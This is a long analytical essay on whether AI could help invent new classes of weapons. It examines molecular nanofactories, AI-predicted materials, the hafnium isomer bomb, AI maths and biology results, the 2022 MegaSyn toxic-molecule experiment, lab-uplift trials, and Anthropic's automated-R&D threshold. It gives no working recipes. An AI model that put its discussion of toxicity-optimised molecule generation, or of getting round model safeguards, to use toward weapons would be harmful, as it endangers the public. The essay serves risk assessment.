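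How far AI moves the world towards that situation depends on what makes a weapon hard to build. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay, distinguishes weapons limited mainly by expertise from those limited by materials and industry. AI can supply expertise, but enriching uranium would still take materials and industrial facilities, so a small group with an excellent AI adviser would still lack a bomb. An unknown weapon might be easier to build than a nuclear one, but nothing suggests that it would be easy.

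Weapons that only a state could build raise a different worry, which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research institute, called the problem of "wonder weapons" in 2025. The first state with sufficiently advanced AI might suddenly gain a decisive military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, while submarines from the current American programme were still entering service. Better sensors could upset the nuclear balance even though they are not a new class of weapon.

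The fear of such an advantage could be dangerous even if the weapon never appeared. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt improvement in AI. A state that is falling behind slowly has little reason to attack its rival, but one that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead all at once would find a first strike more attractive. It might also get little warning. During the Second World War, Soviet scientists inferred the existence of the American bomb project from physicists' silence in the journals, but research inside a data centre might leave no comparable trace.

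80,000 Hours thinks states are more likely than terrorists to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, though it notes that others might steal a model, get round its safeguards or use an openly released one. Pruet and colleagues add that who could do the research depends largely on how much computing power it needs. Small groups could do it if it needs little, but perhaps only the United States and China could if it needs far more than anyone has yet used.

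Finding a weapon can also cost far more than making it. If a state spent billions discovering a weapon that others could copy cheaply, its advantage would last only as long as it kept the discovery secret.

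## Which new kinds of weapon have been proposed, and how well do the proposals stand up?

People have proposed new kinds of weapon, and scientists have argued publicly over some of them for decades. The longest debate is about nanotechnology. New materials have drawn attention more recently because AI systems now predict them in enormous numbers. Other proposals rely on physics that nobody has yet exploited. The best documented of these is for a bomb powered by the metal hafnium, and experimenters tested the proposal's central claim directly.

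### Machines that build molecule by molecule

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions to build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. The popular version of this fear is "grey goo", machines that copy themselves without limit and consume living things for raw material. Grey goo would be a new class of weapon by most definitions, because it would spread like a germ but would not be alive.

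The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He and Drexler debated this in letters to a chemistry magazine, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley's original objection was that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom, which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that an assembler would position molecules without them, as enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells do.

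Smalley argued that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and then they cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. He said that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last reply, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

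The argument about water seems too strong, because chemists already make silicon, metals and diamond without water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the argument. Drexler co-founded the Institute, so it is hardly a neutral source. Smalley's last point is harder to dismiss. If building a machine takes a billion steps and one in a million goes wrong, the machine contains about a thousand mistakes. Drexler expected error rates as low as those of computer circuits, with spare parts to cover the failures, but he based this on calculation, not measurement.

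The New Atlantis (2004), a journal about technology and society, argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Even if that was true, a design that critics have failed to refute may still not work. That same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible.

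Drexler compared his studies to the calculations about nuclear chain reactions that came before the Manhattan Project. The comparison slightly overstates how well supported his studies were. By 1940 Frisch and Peierls could rely on a reaction that several laboratories had observed, whereas Drexler in 2003 was closer to Szilard in 1934, who had a general principle but no proven reaction to carry it out. Unlike Szilard, though, Drexler could point to living cells, which prove that some molecular machines can copy themselves.

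### From grey goo to nanofactories

By the time of the exchange, Drexler no longer thought the technology needed free-living replicators. He told Smalley that a "nanofactory" would sit on a desktop and contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that building a self-replicating machine would be difficult and pointless, and that governments should ban it. They worried more about military uses of nanofactories.

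Drexler reasoned that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a nanofactory would produce a million times as much for its weight as an ordinary factory. It could also build more nanofactories. A state with nanofactories could arm itself very quickly, but many of its weapons might be of familiar kinds. The danger would then come from how quickly and cheaply weapons could be made, and a new mechanism of harm would be only one possible result. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), a book chapter by Phoenix and Mike Treder, says that most nanoscale technologies are not global dangers but that molecular manufacturing may pose several risks "of global scope and high probability".

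Many people who studied catastrophic risk took the possibility seriously at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
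| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median respondent thought a weapon that nobody had built was five times as likely to cause extinction as all nuclear wars, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out people who did not answer, some of whom may have meant zero. Phoenix and Treder also spoke at the conference, which may have made the subject more vivid. The figures are useful mainly as a record of how dangerous a speculative weapon once seemed to people who thought about such risks. They can't be called wrong yet, since most of the period to 2100 is still to come.

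Fear of grey goo has already harmed people. IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotech terrorists apparently don't know what nanotechnology is* reports that a radical group claimed responsibility for at least two bomb attacks on Mexican researchers, and that its manifesto expressed a fear of nanoparticles that reproduce. Nanoparticles are just very small particles and cannot reproduce.

### "Diamondoid bacteria" and AI

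The idea returned in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, described a scenario in which an AI system obtains microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an online discussion, quotes a passage in which these "diamondoid bacteria" live on sunlight and the elements in the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike at a set time. It also repeats Smalley's argument that controlling atoms this precisely requires something very like an enzyme.

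*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, examines whether such machines are feasible. He reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures by mechanical positioning and asked Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. Given how little had worked in the laboratory, titotal thought it unlikely that even a very capable AI could invent the technology quickly. He works on simulations at this scale but says he is not an expert on this subject. He added under the post that the earliest use of "diamondoid bacteria" he could find online was a tweet from September 2021. A search of the scientific literature for the phrase would have found little, although there is a small body of work on the underlying chemistry under other names.

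Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had offered the scenario as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do, so a flaw in one method would not refute his wider argument. titotal replied that he had investigated only one proposed method and had never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole. Both points seem right. But if the scenario stands for any method that a superior intelligence might find, it is an unspecified threat, and no result in chemistry can count against it.

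Known physics does not appear to rule out molecular manufacturing, and 80,000 Hours calls it "scientifically plausible". Researchers have moved and bonded single atoms with the tips of special microscopes, but this is far short of a working factory. Even *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by advocates at the Nanofactory Collaboration, calls the machine "proposed". To build a nanofactory, an AI system would have to find enough reliable reactions, design tools to carry them out, and then guide the construction of several generations of machines, each used to build the next. Better simulation would help with the first two tasks. The third would take laboratory work at every stage, unless a designer could start from living cells, which already copy themselves. A threat such as mirror bacteria would not require a nanofactory.

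### New materials

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for new crystals. It proposes a structure, predicts how stable it would be, checks the promising cases with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation, and learns from the result. In November 2023 its developers announced 2.2 million new structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to be good candidates to make in a laboratory. Other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently.

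At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders while software identifies the product and chooses the next recipe. The team reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days.

Chemists soon questioned both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the lab had probably made a known compound in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the software had misidentified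 it as a predicted compound in which those atoms are ordered. The Berkeley team defended the A-Lab on the more modest grounds that it demonstrated a laboratory can run itself.

These results are nearly three years old, and later systems may do better. But even a perfect GNoME would be poorly suited to finding a new class of weapon. It searches for stable crystals, whereas an explosive is useful because it readily turns into other substances. Its calculations also treat atomic nuclei as fixed and work out how electrons bind them together, so they could not reveal a nuclear process such as fission.

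Chemistry also limits how much energy a new material can hold. Chemical reactions release at most a few electronvolts per atom, while splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. A better material might give an army stronger armour, lighter aircraft or a somewhat more powerful explosive, all of which would improve existing weapons. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, similarly argues that most "nanoweapons" are conventional weapons with a nanoscale ingredient.

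Nerve agents are a better counterexample than plutonium, which was a new material in 1941 and part of a bomb by 1945, but which physicists wanted because they already knew about fission. Nerve agents kill through a small effect on the body's chemistry and release hardly any energy, so the limit on chemical energy does not apply to them. Finding something comparable would mean searching for effects on living things, which GNoME and the A-Lab do not do. For a new material to produce a new class of weapon, an AI system would generally also have to supply the mechanism and a way to make the material in quantity.

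### The hafnium bomb

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in an excited state. One isomer of hafnium-178 stores about 2.45 million electronvolts per nucleus and has a half-life of 31 years. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) cites estimates that a gram of it could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT if something could make it all decay at once. The energy would not come from chemical reactions, fission or fusion, so a weapon based on it would have been an entirely new class.

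In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that they had triggered the release of energy from a nuclear isomer of hafnium. *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (Physics Today, 2004) describes how they aimed a dental X-ray machine at less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer and counted a few per cent more gamma rays at two energies, an excess less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks the journal that published the result had received three comments pointing out that the effect was a million times larger than nuclear theory allowed.

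Peter Zimmerman, who became a science adviser at the US State Department that year, tells the official side in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*. A defence intelligence official told him that Russia was interested in isomers and had a large secret site of unknown purpose, so the site was probably for isomer research. The Pentagon seemed to expect a two-kiloton blast from a five-pound hand grenade. Five pounds of the pure isomer hold only about 0.7 kilotons, so the grenade would have had to release nearly three times the energy it contained. Later estimates put the blast at two tons, but Zimmerman still could not see how the soldier throwing it would survive.

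Zimmerman thought the claim was wrong, but he did not want to repeat the mistake of Stanford Hooper, the admiral remembered for turning Enrico Fermi away when Fermi brought the US Navy news of fission in 1939. Zimmerman therefore commissioned a review from JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the US government. The panel called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It also said that even if a chain reaction were possible, the material would fly apart too early to explode properly. It recommended a decisive experiment with a much stronger X-ray source.

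A team from three national laboratories did that experiment at Argonne, near Chicago, with a beam about 100,000 times as intense. In spring 2001 the team reported no effect. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered. The team removed the aluminium, repeated the experiment in 2002, and again found no effect. Collins then said the new target contained too little of the isomer. Meanwhile, his group reported a stronger signal from a facility in Japan, but a Moscow theorist calculated that the group's proposed mechanism was far too weak. James Carroll, a co-author of the 1999 paper, also found no effect when he tried again with other colleagues.

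By the end of 2002, a second review, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, had concluded that the 1999 paper should not have passed peer review. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, nevertheless set up a panel that year to study how to make the isomer in quantity. William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the panel, asked for someone from the Argonne team to attend its first meeting, along with Collins. According to Physics Today, the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive".

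DARPA had budgeted $30 million for hafnium over fiscal years 2004 and 2005, but cut this roughly in half in spring 2004. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that committees in both houses of Congress then recommended giving the programme none of the $4 million requested for 2005. The House committee noted that distinguished scientists had failed to replicate the result and questioned research on production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. Zimmerman gives much of the credit to a newspaper article that made the project look ridiculous. Even then, he says, the Department of Energy paid for another triggering experiment, whose results had not appeared when he wrote.

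Work on the hafnium bomb cost little by military standards, but it led to two expert reviews and took up the time of several laboratories, Congress and the State Department, which put isomer weapons on its export control list. As Zimmerman recalls, the argument for listing them was that, although they were impossible at present, less than seven years had passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. The same argument could justify listing any implausible weapon, because it relies on an idea that worked and leaves out those that failed.

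Independent confirmation distinguished the two cases. Several laboratories confirmed within months that fission releases neutrons, but five years after Collins's paper, no independent group had confirmed his result. This difference was perhaps less obvious at the time to people outside nuclear physics. A report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said an outsider would have difficulty deciding whether the effect Collins reported deserved substantial resources or came from an overly optimistic reading of the data.

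Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, found that even if Collins's disputed figures were right, the isomer would return at most about a tenth of the energy in the X-rays that triggered it, and far less after counting the energy needed to make the X-rays. He also found that a reactor would produce roughly a billionth of a gram of the isomer from a kilogram of hafnium oxide. He concluded that these limits come from the physics of isomers in general, not from poor engineering.

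Physicists still study how to release energy from isomers. *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering* (2026), a theoretical paper, calculates how electrons might trigger the release in three cases, one of them hafnium-178. This is ordinary nuclear physics and does not make the bomb more plausible, because the bomb would need a chain reaction. To get round Hartouni's limits, an AI system would have to find an effect that nuclear theory does not predict and that the experiments at Argonne missed, rather than just a cleverer design. Someone would then have to confirm the effect in a laboratory.

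AI could more easily produce claims like Collins's, with a named mechanism, impressive numbers and no confirmed effect. Physicists could test his claim because it was specific, but two reviews and two experiments that found no effect took nearly four years and still did not end the programme. If AI systems proposed dozens of such ideas a year, a government would need a quick way to decide which were worth testing.

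## How far can AI take research towards a working device today?

A new weapon normally goes through six stages: an idea, a prediction of what it would do, an experiment that confirms the effect, production of the device or substance in quantity, testing, and use. The hafnium bomb never got past the experimental stage. A project can skip the first two stages, as Schrader's did when he made tabun while looking for an insecticide, but it cannot skip experiment or production.

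There is plenty of public evidence about AI at the first stage and much less at the later ones. Most of the striking results of 2026 are ideas in mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an idea is right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose from the 652 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. He picked 68 that he thought both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models, two from OpenAI and two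 from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

This is the cheap trial and error that Generous and colleagues described, although attempts at important open problems cost roughly a thousand times as much as their figures imply. Even so, $44,000 is far less than the million dollars they allowed for one promising idea from a human team.

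On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it produced a result on perhaps one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

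Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems as of 29 October. OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

### How many of the proofs are right?

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one had spread to two others that depended on it. It revised fourteen more. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

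When a result has no Lean proof, people have to check it, which is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

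A Lean proof can also take a lot of work to write. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues later showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, but by a different argument.

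Even a correct theorem can be far from anything that works. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is right, faster methods exist than most experts believed. But a method that is faster in theory can still be too slow to run on any real computer, so someone would have to write the program and test it.

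Together, these results are strong evidence that AI can now produce original ideas that experts had missed. They are much weaker evidence that AI can find new mechanisms of harm, because a mathematician can define exactly what would count as an answer before the search begins.

### Research that needs judgement

Machine-learning experiments are programs, so an AI agent can run them without a laboratory, but someone still has to decide whether the results answer the question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

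Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of new work on questions they have already answered their own way. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. But the original authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, and their verdict suggests that an agent can carry out a study competently without producing research that a specialist would accept. A weapons programme would face this problem whenever it had to choose which of many ideas to test in an expensive experiment.

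### A disputed discovery in biology

Anthropic's first announcement from its molecular biology laboratory, in September 2026, went a stage further than mathematics because it included experiments. The company had about 950 agents search a database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of one type of enzyme. They worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes, and picked out 20 for closer study, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists carried out all the experiments.

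Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had found the key pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published its work but had shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. In a statement quoted by The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

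The discovery is much stronger evidence of AI's abilities if the agents found the pattern unaided, in a good deal less time than specialists had taken, than if Claude had already learned where to look. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which happened.

Both sides would probably agree that the work is at an early stage. Anthropic does not know what the enzyme system does, and outside scientists quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* call the findings interesting but preliminary. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. AI therefore seems to have saved a good deal of time in choosing what to investigate, but finding out what the system does could still take years.

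### The 40,000 molecules of 2022

The best-known example of AI at the prediction stage is now fairly old. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose MegaSyn program designed possible medicines and rejected those likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, the company's scientists set the program to favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic. The scientists made none of them.

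The known agents on the list suggest that the predictions had some value, but they give little indication of how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Programs of this kind learn from measurements of existing compounds, and they become less reliable as a molecule differs more from those compounds. A computer can also generate a molecule that no chemist can make, or one that breaks down before anyone could use it. Drug companies face the same problem, and roughly nine in ten candidate medicines that reach human trials fail, even after years of laboratory work. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of finding a working poison, because a poison, unlike a medicine, does not have to be safe.

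Even a correct prediction would describe only what a molecule does once it reaches its target in the body. A weapon also has to be produced in sufficient quantity, survive storage, and reach the people it is meant to harm. A molecule's MegaSyn score provides little information about whether it would meet these requirements.

MegaSyn showed that prediction had become easy for a well-studied kind of harm. Its molecules would have been new agents within an existing category of weapon, because the search relied on decades of toxicity data. It was also a specialised program that tests of large general models would not cover. Raman, Madkour and colleagues similarly argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities can miss the risks of combining current models with smaller, specialised tools.

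### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet, on tasks that together modelled a standard procedure in virology. The main measure was how many people completed the whole procedure, which four did in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

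With so few successes, a wide range of effects remains possible. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably, but most likely it helped them modestly.

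The trial took place in summer 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with 2026 models. It also studied beginners following known procedures. The people most likely to develop a new class of weapon are trained scientists, who already have laboratory skills but would have no procedure to follow. No trial has measured how much AI helps them.

### Production, testing and use

The best evidence on the last three stages comes from history, and it mostly concerns known weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group, had trained chemists and built a large plant to make sarin, an agent that other chemists had discovered more than fifty years before. The plant never worked as planned. In 1995 the group released impure sarin in the Tokyo subway, using a crude method to spread it. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far less harm than the group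 had hoped to cause. A group with a new class of weapon would face the same problems of production and delivery without anyone else's experience to learn from.

AI already helps with ordinary engineering. Generous and colleagues mention that NASA uses it in designing complex systems and that it has changed how the major chip companies lay out their chips. In both cases the engineers had factories, suppliers and a clear idea of what they wanted. There is no public case of AI taking a weapon based on a new physical mechanism through production and testing. A secret programme could have done so, but it would still have needed materials and a place to work.

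Software is an exception because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy, and its author can test it on a copy of the target. An AI system that can write a working attack can therefore go through every stage without a laboratory, so the evidence from chemistry and biology is no reason to worry less about software weapons.

### The case that the laboratory sets the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the general sceptical argument that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance, because developers have to learn from real use as well as from computation. Self-driving cars, for example, improved slowly because mistakes on the road can kill, so developers had to gather experience with care. Much useful knowledge is also tacit, a skill that people have never fully written down, so a model cannot learn it just by reading.

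Tacit knowledge has been important in weapons work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers and argued in 1995 that the designers' judgement came partly from undocumented experience. They suggested that if designers stopped passing on this skill, the world could to some extent lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Bostrom's claim that nobody can un-invent a technology may therefore be too strong, at least for weapons that depend on such skill.

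A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much the slow stages matter. If AI makes a share *f* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the project's time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
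| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If laboratory work and construction take up half of a project's time, using AI to speed up the other half can at most double the project's speed, however capable the AI is. For the project to finish ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work.

The atomic bomb is a rough example. Nearly four of the six years and eight months between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima passed before the United States began a real programme. If AI had eliminated that period, the bomb would have arrived about two and a half times as fast. But much of that time was spent persuading officials, which better physics might not have shortened. AI could also have sped up some of the later design work.

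Only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to weapons. They write mainly about how AI spreads through the economy, where safety rules and cautious customers slow new products. Someone developing an illegal weapon can ignore the rules and may accept accidents that would ruin a car company. But secrecy also causes delays, because a small hidden group cannot easily hire specialists or ask other laboratories why an experiment failed. The sceptics' strongest point is that somebody has to physically do the experiments and make the product.

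### Faster simulations and automated laboratories

Those who expect AI to go faster reply that it can also shorten the experimental stage, because simulation can replace some experiments. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a weather model that is reportedly 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, the field would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s.

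Both systems learned from data that people had already collected. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and FourCastNet learned from nearly forty years of weather records. Similarly, after its last test explosion in 1992, the United States relied on simulations and smaller experiments to judge its nuclear warheads, but it could check the results against records of more than a thousand earlier explosions. A truly new mechanism would have no such record, so only an experiment could show whether a simulation had left something out.

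In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed experiments, machines carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and cut the production cost to 40 per cent below the previous best. People still had to handle some of the materials and improve the procedures.

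The companies reported this result themselves, and it concerns one protein. But it is better evidence than a prediction, because the laboratory made the protein and measured how much it had made. It also weakens part of the sceptical argument by showing that AI can shorten each experiment as well as the time people spend thinking between experiments. The approach worked because the goal was a single number that a machine could measure. When the goal is less clear, a laboratory can run experiments faster than its software can interpret them, as the dispute over the A-Lab's supposedly new compounds suggests.

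Laboratories of this kind are still far from universal. Anthropic, which has some of the world's strongest models, relied on human scientists for its enzyme experiments in September 2026, though its chief executive did not rule out letting Claude operate the equipment in future. Automation would still leave some delays. A robot can grow a thousand cell cultures at once, but they take as long to grow as a single culture, and an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. AI is therefore likely to speed up the development of a working device most where experiments are small, quick and independent of one another, and least where each attempt requires a new factory.

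## Can general research ability serve as a warning sign for unknown weapons?

Inventing any new class of weapon takes research, because someone has to find an idea, predict its effect and confirm it by experiment. A developer could therefore measure an AI model's general research ability as a proxy for its ability to invent weapons. If inventing a new weapon always requires strong research ability, then a model without that ability cannot do it, and the developer can rule out that risk without identifying specific weapons.

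Inventing any new weapon takes some minimum level of research ability. A model below that level lacks the ability to invent even the weapons that nobody has thought of yet. A model above it might still fail, because it could lack a crucial fact, as Szilard did before the discovery of fission, or a laboratory, or luck.

Nobody knows how high *r* is, and history suggests that it may be quite low. Frisch and Peierls were outstanding physicists, but Schrader was an industrial chemist who found tabun by accident. A test that flags only models as good as the world's best scientists might miss a model as good as Schrader.

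The argument also leaves out the research ability of the person using the model, who may need the model only to supply what they lack. A military toxicologist in 1933 might have needed only a simple search program that turned up Lange and von Krueger's report. To clear a model, a developer therefore also has to show that a model with weak research ability gives little uplift to skilled researchers.

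### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The closest thing to this proposal in a developer's published policy is Anthropic's threshold for "Automated R&D in key domains". In the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold applies to AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it tests only for AI research.

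Anthropic gives two reasons for this choice. AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, and is easier to assess than other fields. It could also speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats in the policy, "and more", would develop very quickly. When Anthropic introduced an AI research threshold in October 2024, it also said that the ability to do AI research might be an early warning sign of automated research in other fields.

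These reasons support different conclusions about weapons. If AI systems are better at AI research than at physics or chemistry, a model that fails at AI research will most likely fail at weapons research too, so the test errs on the side of caution. The argument about speed doesn't depend on a link between skill at AI research and skill at weapons research. A model that is excellent at AI research but hopeless at chemistry could still help build a successor that is good at both, so on this argument, a model crossing the threshold is more a reason to worry about later models than about the model tested.

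A model could meet the threshold by substitution, meaning it could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" would also meet the threshold. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

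Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent of 0.75 is used to account for duplicated work, doubling the rate would take about 2.5 times the research effort, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

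In July 2026 Anthropic said it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress constant. This makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. But it makes the threshold a weaker sign of research ability, because the same model could meet it when chips are plentiful and miss it during a shortage.

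The threshold is also very high for a test of the ability to invent a weapon. Schrader had one assistant when he made tabun, and a model could match the two men without being nearly able to replace the research staff of a leading AI company. So a model below Anthropic's threshold may still be above *r*. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards.

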